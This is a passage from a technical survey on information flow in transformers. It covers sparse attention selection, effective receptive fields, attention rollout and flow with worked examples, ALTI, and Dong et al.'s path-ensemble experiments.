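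| 64 | 50.7 | 66.4 | 62.9 |
| 128 | 62.2 | 70.9 | 70.7 |
| 256 | 69.1 | 71.6 | 71.6 |

Shuffling clearly beats a plain window. Its advantage over MoBA is 3.5 points at 64 and almost zero at 128, although the paper's text gives 3 to 7 points at both sizes. All the results use a single random seed. On three of the seven tests, a plain window of 128 scored exactly the same as full attention, probably because those prompts mostly fit inside it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well random links would work on a long document, where the relevant token is unlikely to fall in any given window.

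### Selecting text by content

With content-based selection, each token reads only the few distant parts of the text that look relevant. MoBA, from Moonshot AI, divides the text into blocks and averages the keys in each one. *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention via Dynamic Routing* (2026) describes how the model compares each query with these averages and keeps the $k$ blocks that match best, always including the query's own. The model then computes normal attention over every token in those blocks. In the Qwen3 test, $k$ was 2, so each query could read only one block besides its own.

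Averaging can hide the token that matters. *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (2025) writes the score of the right block as

$$s = \frac{1}{B}\Big(q\cdot k^* + \sum_{k\ne k^*} q\cdot k\Big),$$

where $B$ is the number of tokens in the block and $k^*$ is the key that the query should find. Suppose that key matches the query with a score of 10, while the others vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In a block of 16 tokens, the right key adds 0.63 to the average, about 2.6 times the random variation from the other keys. In a block of 512 it adds only 0.02, less than half the random variation, so the right block would often lose to an irrelevant one.

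DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects individual tokens instead. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced it into an existing model through further training, and *LiteTopK* (2026) describes it as the foundation of the widely deployed V3.2 and V4 models. A small component called the *lightning indexer* scores each earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$. *AttentionIndex* (2026) gives the score as

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s).$$

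The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, each with its own query and weight, and ReLU replaces negative matches with zero. The main attention then reads only the tokens with the highest scores, 2,048 of them in the version that *IndexCache* (2026) describes. In training, the indexer first learns to imitate the full attention pattern while the rest of the model stays fixed, and then the whole model trains with selection switched on. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its computation grows quadratically with sequence length, but each score takes much less computation than one in the main attention.

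DeepSeek-V4-Flash combines selection with compression. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 of its 41 global attention layers select the top 512 entries, while the other 20 read a cache compressed at 128 to 1. For 100,000 tokens, that cache has about 780 entries. The compressed cache provides a short route to distant text without a selector, but each entry has to represent many tokens.

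With content-based selection, a token is one hop away only if the selector picks it. Otherwise the information has to come through another position that read the token, or through a later layer in which the selector picks the token. No formula gives the number of hops in advance, because it depends on the text and on how reliable the selector is.

Researchers measure that reliability as *recall*, the share of the correct choices that the selector finds, but they define "correct" differently. *Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention* (2025) compares the choices of the indexer in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with the tokens that each head would rank highest under exact attention. The indexer selects one set of tokens for all the heads in a layer, so it can't match every head when their top tokens differ. *AttentionIndex* tests faster ways of searching the indexer's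 scores and uses an easier standard, counting a choice as correct if the indexer would have made it after scoring every token. Perfect recall would therefore not show that the indexer itself had found the right tokens.

*Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* (2026) compares, on 100 prompts, eight selected blocks with the eight that a reference based on full attention would choose. The paper's own selector had the highest recall of those tested and captured nearly as much attention as the reference. However, both sets always include the first, previous and current blocks, so recall is at least 37.5% whatever else the selector chooses. A recall of 75% would mean that the selector had found three of the other five reference blocks.

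A few thousand tokens may be enough if attention is already concentrated. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, 95% of the attention fell on about 32 positions in texts of 2,000 tokens and about 140 in texts of 32,000, both far below 2,048. Still, the remaining 5% could include a token that the answer depends on.

### How far information gets in practice

The hop counts above depend only on which links are permitted, but the learned weight on a permitted link may be negligible, as Parviz, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) note in *NearFormer*, a study of graph data.

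The distinction between theoretical and effective reach comes from image models. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) measured influence by sending a gradient from one output back to the input. Influence formed a bell curve around the center, and skip connections, the counterpart of the residual stream, made the effective field smaller. *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) applied the idea to language models and found that the region a model actually uses is crucial to how well it handles texts longer than its training texts.

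*Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, from MIT HAN Lab, puts the effective reach of stacked windows at roughly one window's length, however many layers the model has. Each layer dilutes distant information by averaging, and the residual stream mostly preserves what was already at the position. In *Stacking SWA Notes*, lxyuan0420 gives an example in which each layer keeps 95% of the current vector and takes 5% from the window. A token's influence then falls to 0.05 after one hop, 0.0025 after two and 0.000125 after three.

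These numbers are for a single route, but a deep model has many. With 32 layers, the three hops can take place in 4,960 different combinations of layers, and the contributions from all of them add up. If each layer spreads its 5% evenly over the window, about 7% of the weight at a position comes from more than two windows back, and less than 0.1% from more than four. Under these assumptions, more layers extend the reach, but it remains far short of the theoretical 32 windows. A trained head that concentrates on one token could carry a much stronger signal.

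*Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites measurements suggesting that effective reach in language models grows more slowly than the number of layers and favors recent tokens. In Jin and Sui's test, a window of 128 tokens cut Qwen3-8B's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 64.0% to 22.6%, even though a few layers of windows should span such prompts. But Qwen3 was trained with full attention, so its training didn't require it to pass information along in several short steps.

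Huang (2026), in *Power-based Partial Attention*, varied the amount of attention directly through a parameter $p$. Computation grows as $n^{1+p}$ for $n$ tokens, from a sliding window at $p=0$ to full attention at $p=1$. At 100,000 tokens, $p=0.5$ means roughly 316 reads per position. Most of the improvement in performance came within a narrow range of $p$, and some setting below 1 was enough to match full attention.

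A larger window can even make a model worse at using distant text. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* found this in models that combine windowed attention with recurrent layers. During training, a large window gives the model access to most of the information it needs, so the recurrent layers don't learn to retain distant information as well. In models that alternate windowed and full attention, wide windows similarly made the full-attention layers less useful. But very small windows hurt performance even on tasks with short texts.

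## Attention rollout and attention flow

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to estimate how much information reaches a position from each input token, which hop counts do not measure. Both methods combine the attention weights of all the layers. They start at one position in an upper layer, follow every path back to the input and give each input token a score. *Attention rollout* treats the weights as proportions and multiplies them along each path, while *attention flow* treats them as the capacities of pipes.

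Abnar and Zuidema wanted to replace the common shortcut of reading a token's importance directly from the attention weights in an upper layer. By that layer, the vector at a word such as "clock" also contains information from other words, so a large weight on that position is weak evidence about the word itself. In the examples they plotted, the weights above the third layer were also almost uniform.

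### The residual correction

Attention weights leave out the residual stream. Abnar and Zuidema first average the weights over the heads in a layer. They then add the identity matrix $I$ to the resulting matrix $A$ and halve the sum, so that each row still adds up to 1:

$$\hat A = 0.5A + 0.5I.$$

Half of each new vector then counts as coming from the position itself and half as coming through attention.

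Take the text "Old clocks stop", with one token per word, a causal mask and two layers that happen to have the same weights. Suppose "clocks" divides its attention equally between "old" and itself, while "stop" gives 0.2 to "old", 0.6 to "clocks" and 0.2 to itself. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.2&0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

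Each row belongs to the position that reads, and each column to the position it reads from.

### Rollout and flow on three tokens

Six paths lead from the input to the position of "stop" after layer 2. For each path, the table gives the corrected weights of the two steps, their product (which rollout uses), and the smaller of the two weights (which flow uses).

| Input token | Position after layer 1 | Layer 1 weight | Layer 2 weight | Product | Smaller weight |
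|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| old | clocks | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| old | stop | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| clocks | clocks | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.3 |
| clocks | stop | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| stop | stop | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

Rollout adds the products for each input token. "Old" gets 0.1 + 0.075 + 0.06 = 0.235, "clocks" gets 0.225 + 0.18 = 0.405, and "stop" gets 0.36. Matrix multiplication performs the same sum, so the three scores are the last row of $\hat A\hat A$. For $L$ layers, rollout is the product

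$$\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1.$$

Rollout's matrix product is the same as the one in Lee and Clark's bound, apart from a factor of one half per layer. Rollout interprets each entry as the share a token contributed, whereas in the bound it is only an upper limit on the token's influence.

In attention flow, each edge's weight is its capacity, so a path can carry no more than its smallest weight. A token's score is the *maximum flow* between it and the upper position, which is the most that can pass through the network if no edge exceeds its capacity and as much leaves each intermediate node as enters it. With two layers, the paths from one token never share an edge, so its score is the sum of the smaller weight on each path. "Old" gets 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.45, "clocks" gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and "stop" gets 0.6. In a deeper network, the paths share edges and adding them up would use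 the same capacity twice, so computing the score requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

The flow scores add up to 1.65 because each token's flow is computed separately, with the network's full capacity available. Flow also gives "clocks" and "stop" equal scores, whereas rollout scored "clocks" higher. Abnar and Zuidema saw a similar difference in their model, where flow spread its scores over a group of important tokens and rollout was more concentrated. Flow takes much more computation. They estimate that making a text ten times as long multiplies the computation by 100 for rollout and by 10,000 for flow.

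Both methods need care under a causal mask, because more paths lead to the last position from early tokens than from late ones. Abnar and Zuidema worked without a mask and advised correcting for this imbalance before applying the methods to a decoder. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extended flow to decoders with a correction for position. The paper describes the bias as favoring later tokens, but if every permitted edge in the example had the same capacity, the earlier token "old" would get three times the flow of "stop". Later work found that the scores correlate with token position, and a newer method scores a token by its single strongest path.

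### Comparing the scores with the model's behavior

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", even though "cabinets" is closer. The model made its prediction from the vector at a special classification token and was right 96% of the time.

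They compared the scores for that token with two other measures of importance. The first, called *blank-out*, replaces each word in turn with a placeholder and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The second is the gradient of the output with respect to each word's embedding. The table shows average rank correlations over 2,000 test sentences, where 1 means two methods rank the words in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

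| Score | Blank-out, layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Gradient, layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the upper layers, both methods clearly improve on raw attention. But the raw weights in layer 1, where each position still holds only its own word, match blank-out almost as well as six layers of rollout does. On this task, tracing the paths therefore added little to the first layer's raw weights, except that flow matched the gradients somewhat better. The results also varied a lot from sentence to sentence, with standard deviations above 0.2.

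A sentence that the model misclassified gives both methods some support of a different kind. The subject of its missing verb was "the female", but both methods gave a high score to an earlier plural noun. Replacing that noun with a singular name changed the model's answer, so the model had relied on the wrong word.

The methods did much worse on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, after fine-tuning for sentiment. Over 100 sentences, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The ranking may be harder to recover because sentiment can depend on many words, while subject-verb agreement usually depends on one noun.

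Even a high correlation supports only each token's total score. The correlation would be just as high if the information had travelled along different paths from the ones that contributed most to that score.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

A year earlier, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace had used similar comparisons to argue against reading attention weights as explanations. They studied mostly recurrent models with one attention layer, on tasks such as text classification and question answering. The weights often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. They also found that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. They argued that if a model would have given the same answer while attending to other words, its attention to the original words can't be the reason for the answer.

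In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace, who had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the model fixed. A real model has to compute its weights with the same parameters for every input, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to attend differently from the original while making similar predictions. They then used each model's weights to guide a simpler classifier that processed each word without its context. This classifier did better with the original weights than with the alternatives, which suggests that training had put useful information about the words into the original weights. They also found that on some tasks a model with uniform attention did about as well as one with learned attention, which makes those tasks a poor test because the model hardly needs attention to solve them.

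The two sets of results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction need not depend on the model's particular attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights can still indicate which words matter. Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation must give the actual cause of an answer or only a plausible account of it. Abnar and Zuidema accept that attention is not the same as explanation but think it can offer meaningful interpretations. Jain and Wallace's result matters more for tracing information, because a path with a large weight may make no difference to the answer.

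### What the weights leave out

Some of the mismatch has a simpler cause, since a large weight can fall on a small value vector. Like Elhage and colleagues, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiply the weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Their score for what position $i$ receives from position $j$ is

$$\|A_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O\|.$$

If one token has an attention weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2, the second contributes five times as much to the head's output.

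This changed the interpretation of BERT's attention, because its heads often put large weights on the token that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the weight on this token and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely canceled out. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were no smaller.

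A further test applied the score, which combines attention weights with vector lengths, to a German-to-English translation model, using attention to guess which German word each English word translates. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with vector lengths included. GIZA++, a dedicated alignment program, reached 21.0%. The test compares these guesses with human-made answers, but a model could attend to the right German word without using it in the translation.

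Rollout's equal split between attention and the residual stream is another weak point. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) cites evidence that attention has much less influence than the residual stream in BERT. In "Old clocks stop", giving the residual stream a share of 0.9 instead of 0.5 changes the rollout scores from 0.235, 0.405 and 0.36 to about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.85. The highest score moves from "clocks" to "stop", although the attention weights are the same.

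Ferrando and colleagues measure the split instead of assuming it. Their method, ALTI, writes the output $y_i$ of an attention block as a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each position $j$, plus a constant. These vectors include the effects of the value and output matrices, the residual stream and the normalization step. A vector gets more credit the closer it is to the whole output:

$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big).$$

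Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A few very large entries distort this sum less than they distort the usual (Euclidean) length. Suppose an output of (4, 1) is the sum of (5, 1) and (−1, 0). If credit were proportional to length, the second vector would get about a sixth of it. ALTI gives it none because it points away from the output, even though removing it would change the output.

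ALTI then multiplies its contribution matrices across layers, as in rollout. Ferrando and colleagues tested it by removing the highest-scoring words, up to half the text, and measuring the average drop in the probability of the model's answer. A larger drop means the method found words the answer depended on. The table shows results for BERT. Globenc combines rollout with vector lengths and normalization. Integrated gradients was the best gradient method on average.

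| Method | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |
| Globenc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |

Plain rollout came last on all four. In a version of ALTI that used ordinary distance, replacing the measure of closeness with vector length reduced the drop on short film reviews from 0.300 to 0.134. How a method scores each layer therefore matters a great deal, even when the way it combines layers stays the same.

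ALTI still leaves out the MLPs, which can strengthen or erase information from another token. It also leaves out the final classifier, so a word gets the same score no matter which answer one wants to explain.

### Generalized attention flow

Gradients can make the scores specific to a chosen output. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) multiply each attention weight by the gradient of that output with respect to the weight, replace negative products with zero, and average over the heads to get each edge's capacity. An edge with a large weight then has little capacity if changing the weight would hardly affect the output.

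They also compute one flow for all the tokens together, but that flow can be divided among the tokens in many ways. In "Old clocks stop", the edges leading back from "stop" have a total capacity of 1, so the three words share a flow of 1. "Old" can receive anything from 0.1 to 0.45 without changing the total, and a standard algorithm returns whichever solution it reaches first. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built each network in two equivalent ways and got different scores for every sentence they tried. To get a single best solution, they add a penalty that rises steeply as the flow on any edge approaches zero or full capacity.

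With this change, they prove that the scores are *Shapley values*, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible group. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had claimed this for the original method in 2021, but Metzger and colleagues pointed out that tokens can compete for the same capacity, so what one token adds depends on which others are present. They avoided this competition by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows, and called the proof trivial. The 2025 proof also defines the payoff as a sum of individual flows. Neither proof concerns what the model would do without a token, so calling the scores Shapley values is not evidence that they reflect the model's behavior.

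Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested their method by masking the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens and averaging the drop in the probability of the model's answer. The table compares their method with simpler ones and with the best competing method on each dataset.

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow | Weights × gradients | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.405 |
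| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 | 0.371 |
| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 | 0.393 |

Adding gradients improved on plain flow on every dataset, but the lead over the best competing method was large only on IMDB. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest, but did not test, that slang and typing errors hurt their method on Yelp. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, so its advantage in the verb experiment doesn't carry over to text classification in general. A follow-up paper, *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026), applies PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, to a graph weighted by attention and gradients, and reports further gains, especially on long texts.

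### Fixed weights

Rollout and flow both treat the attention weights as fixed, so they miss any influence a word has through queries and keys. If "stop" gives 0.6 of its attention to "clocks" only because an earlier head copied "old" into the key for "clocks", rollout still gives "old" a score of 0.235, the same as if "old" had not affected that weight.

The measures of importance in these experiments do include a word's influence on the attention weights. When Abnar and Zuidema blank out a word, the model recomputes all its attention weights, so the change in its answer reflects both the lost content and any change in where the heads attend. Their rollout and flow scores omit this second effect, which may explain some of the gap between those scores and the blank-out results. Vector lengths and ALTI's contributions also omit it, since they change only how much credit an attended position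 receives. The gradients in generalized attention flow measure how an attention weight affects the answer, but not how the words affect that weight.

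## An experiment on short and long paths through the layers

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) split trained transformers into separate paths, ran groups of these paths alone and measured how often each group gave the right answer, whereas rollout and flow score paths by their attention weights. Short paths did far better than long ones. Dong and colleagues concluded that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks, a collection of small models whose outputs are added together.

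### Splitting a network into paths

Take a network with attention layers and a residual stream but no MLPs. Let $X$ be the table of input vectors, with one row per position. A head with attention matrix $A$ adds $AXM$ to the stream, where $M = W_VW_O$ is its OV circuit. With two layers of one head each, the output is

$$X + A_1XM_1 + A_2XM_2 + A_2A_1XM_1M_2.$$

Each term is a path. The first skips both layers, the next two pass through one head each, and the last passes through both heads. Lee and Clark's bound has the same four combinations of attention matrices. This sum also includes the OV circuits, so it gives the exact output if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the attention patterns from the full run.

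With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, a path goes through one of the heads in each layer or takes the *skip connection*, the residual stream's direct route past the layer. Dong and colleagues define a path's length as the number of heads it passes through. The number of paths of length $l$ is

$$\binom{L}{l}H^l,$$

where the first factor counts the ways to choose the $l$ layers and the second counts the ways to choose a head in each.

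With 12 layers of 12 heads, there are $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion. Only 145 of them have length 0 or 1, about 6 in $10^{12}$. The mean length is $12 \times 12/13 \approx 11.1$, and about 77% of the paths pass through 11 or 12 heads. These figures depend only on $L$ and $H$, so training doesn't change them and they don't show which paths matter.

A path through 11 heads can make from 0 to 11 hops, because a head can attend from a position to itself. Each path also covers many routes between positions. In "Old clocks stop", a single path through two heads includes the two-hop route from "old" through "clocks" to "stop", and the one-hop route where the first head moves information from "old" to "stop" and the second keeps it there. A long path doesn't necessarily connect distant tokens.

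### Why attention alone makes positions alike

Dong and colleagues expected long paths to be weak because attention averages vectors. Without skip connections, each new vector is a weighted average of the old ones, transformed by the OV circuit, so the vectors at different positions tend to become more alike with every layer. If they become identical, they no longer contain any information that distinguishes the positions. The table of vectors then has rank 1, so researchers call this *rank collapse*.

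Suppose two positions hold the numbers 0.5 and −0.5, and each can attend to both. A single head uses each number as its query, key and value. The first position's scores are 0.25 for itself and −0.25 for the other position, so its attention weights are about 0.62 and 0.38 and its new number is 0.12. The second position's new number is −0.12.

The scores are products of the values, so as the values shrink, the scores shrink too and the weights become almost equal. Each further layer roughly cubes the first value, which falls to 0.0018 after two layers and to 0.000000006 after three. If the weights stayed the same, each further layer would shrink the values only by a factor of about four.

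The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let $r$ measure how far the vectors are from being identical. The differences in attention between positions are then at most on the order of $r^2$, and they multiply vectors that differ by about $r$, which gives $r^3$. Over $L$ layers,

$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the weight matrices and $d$ is the number of entries in a query. This is *doubly exponential* because the exponent $3^L$ itself grows exponentially. The bound guarantees collapse only if $\sqrt{c}\,r_0$ is below 1, and for larger weights or more varied inputs it says nothing. Even so, when Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT and two related models, the vectors quickly became alike.

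A skip connection adds the old value back. In the two-position example, the first value becomes 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62 and the second becomes −0.62, so they move apart. The path of length 0 carries the input to the output unchanged. Dong and colleagues prove that, at any depth, infinitely many settings of the weights keep the vectors at least as different as they were at the start. Their example sets every value matrix to zero, so it shows that collapse can be avoided, but not that a useful model avoids it. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites later work on conditions under which skip connections alone fail to prevent collapse.

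Experiments on trained networks support the idea that skip connections help prevent rank collapse. *Force without transmission* (2026) caused collapse in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters by weakening the skip connection. With the connection intact, neither larger initial weights nor a gradual increase in weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero, caused a collapse. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that when collapse occurs at the start of training, the gradients for the queries and keys vanish, which can stop the model from learning where to attend.

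MLPs can also slow the collapse. Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalization, which rescales each vector, plays no role, but *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) refuted this. The paper also showed that attention alone still causes exponential collapse under a mask, though local or sparse masks slow it.

The bound is for networks without skip connections, and Dong and colleagues extend it to the long paths of ordinary transformers, which is doubtful. The collapse is so fast because the attention weights even out as the vectors become alike. With skip connections, the vectors can stay different and the heads can keep concentrating on particular tokens. For example, two heads that each read only the previous token form a path of length 2 that moves vectors two places without averaging any of them.

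### Running paths in isolation

Dong and colleagues therefore tested the paths directly. They trained six-layer transformers on three tasks with all paths active. They then drew random sets of same-length paths, summed each set's outputs, normalized the sum and used it alone to make the model's predictions.

| Task | Prediction | Heads per layer | Length-1 paths / all paths | Accuracy of length-1 paths |
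|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | A random yes-or-no label for each token in 500 sentences | 2 | 12 / 729 | Above 0.8 |
| Sorting | The alphabetical rank of each of 8 letters | 2 | 12 / 729 | Above 0.6 |
| Convex hull | Whether each of 10 points lies on the outer boundary of the set | 3 | 18 / 4,096 | Above 0.65 |

Random guessing scores 0.5 on memorization and about 0.125 on sorting. The convex hull baseline always gave the more common answer. Long paths did little better than these baselines on any task, although the gap between short and long paths was smaller for the convex hull. As expected, paths of length 0 carried no useful information, since they bring in nothing from other positions.

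The result shows that short paths alone can account for much of these models' performance. It is weaker evidence that long paths are useless. A sample of 12 paths can include every path of length 1 in the two-head models, but at most 5% of the 240 paths of length 4. Training also optimizes the sum of all paths, so some may be useful only as corrections. A long path that lowers the score of one likely wrong answer would seem useless when tested alone, but removing it could cause errors. A better test of whether the model needs the long paths would be to remove them and keep everything else.

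A path's length also doesn't count the earlier layers that influence its attention patterns. A path that skips every layer except layer 5 has length 1, but the queries and keys of its one head are computed from a stream to which four layers have already written. Induction heads, which copy earlier text, depend on an earlier head in this way.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the paths are interdependent, since they share heads and attention patterns. But a short path through a late head also needs the earlier layers to set its attention weights, whereas each member of an ordinary ensemble can run without the others. The phrase "ensemble of shallow networks" therefore describes how many heads content passes through better than it describes how much computation the answer requires.

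The models are also tiny, with vectors of 48 to 250 numbers, and none of the three tasks is language modeling. Dong and colleagues report the same trend at other model sizes, but sorting eight letters with a six-layer model may require little use of long paths.

### The earlier result on image networks

The idea of an ensemble came from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), which studied convolutional image classifiers with skip connections. In these networks, a path either enters or skips each module, so 54 modules give $2^{54}$ paths with an average length of 27. The average path in a transformer is longer relative to the network's depth because each layer has many heads but only one way to skip.

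Veit and colleagues found that the gradient reaching the input along an individual path fell roughly exponentially with the path's length. They multiplied the average gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length and found that almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 modules at each step, so that path lengths centered on 11.5. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, but the difference was not statistically significant.

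They also deleted modules from a trained network. Removing almost any single module made no noticeable difference, even though it cut half of the paths. In a network without skip connections, removing any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten modules at random raised the error to around 20%. Deletions mostly destroy long paths. Deleting ten modules leaves 34% of the paths of length 5 but only about 0.04% of those of length 27.

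The retraining experiment goes further than the path-isolation test, because it shows a network can reach the same accuracy when training uses only short paths. But it concerns training, while Dong and colleagues tested a finished model's answers. Image classification also gives little indication of what a language model needs to combine facts from different parts of a text.

### Depth in large language models

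Work on large language models has mostly tested whole layers, since there are far too many paths to examine. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on math problems, and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on later layers. The effect was much smaller in the second half, although skipping a late layer still changed the model's prediction.

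They then skipped the layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. The information that later positions take from earlier ones therefore comes mostly from the first half, while the second half mainly adjusts each position's own prediction. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar pattern in models of protein sequences.

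This fits the view that many long paths contribute little, but it doesn't mean the model is an ensemble of shallow networks. Csordás and colleagues also removed one layer's output from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the change spread. A few pairs of layers, not always close together, had strong direct effects on later positions. They interpret these as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads. A few long paths may therefore be essential even if most contribute almost nothing.

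Some measures make depth look less used than it is. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) compare the contents of the stream after different layers. Their score is 1 if the contents are all alike and equals the number of layers if they are unrelated. But the stream keeps everything that earlier layers added, so even 32 layers with unrelated outputs would score only 1.94. Fifteen of the sixteen language models scored below this kind of reference value, largely because different layers make similar changes. Gahtan and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of unused depth. Similar layers could improve a prediction by averaging out one another's errors. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes this averaging as one of three possible uses of depth.

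Researchers disagree about whether models use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that they do, using 20 examples at each level of difficulty. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached the same conclusion for Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They located the point where layers switch from erasing what is in the stream to strengthening it. On a test of everyday language, this point was 58% to 69% of the way through the standard models and showed no steady trend with size. Their other measures were less stable, and one gave effective depths of 20, 1 and 24 for the same 28-layer model on three tasks.

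Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, used a more controlled task and found some evidence of the opposite. Their models read a chain of family relations, such as a son's sister, and had to name the resulting relation in one word. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in the text, then restored the original vector at one position and layer at a time. In longer chains, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers, and the models spent more layers combining information across positions. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed this by averaging over many answer tokens. Their evidence is limited too. They used at most 30 examples per setting, and information reached the final position earlier in longer chains only when the relations were simple.

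Training also affects which paths a model uses. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family task, more information passed through the words for intermediate relations, and the models used more of their layers to combine it. These models did worse on chains longer than those in training, while models with changes only to their attention weights kept their accuracy. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that later layers are more essential in models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly.

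## Why early tokens have more paths to the answer

Dong and colleagues sorted paths by the number of heads they pass through. Sorting them by starting position shows a different imbalance, because under a causal mask, tokens near the beginning of a text have far more paths to the final position, where the model predicts the next token, than tokens near the end.

### Counting the paths

In each layer, information can stay where it is or move forward by any number of positions. A path from position $s$ to position $t$ through $L$ layers therefore divides the distance $t-s$ into $L$ steps, some of which may be zero. Each division corresponds to a row of $t-s$ dots with $L-1$ dividers placed among them, so the number of paths is

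$$\binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}.$$

For "old" and "stopped", which are two positions apart in "The old clock stopped", a two-layer model gives $\binom{3}{1} = 3$ paths. In a 28-layer model, the final token has one path to its own final vector. The token before it has 28 paths to that vector, a token ten places back has about 348 million, and a token 100 places back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. Without the mask, every pair of positions in a text of $n$ tokens would have the same number of paths, $n^{L-1}$ in an $L$-layer model.

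A token with more paths to the answer doesn't necessarily have more influence on it, because each path may have a tiny weight. If the weights on attention and the residual stream add up to 1 at each layer, as in rollout, then the weights of all the paths into a position also add up to 1. The combined weight of the $3 \times 10^{27}$ paths from one token therefore can't exceed 1.

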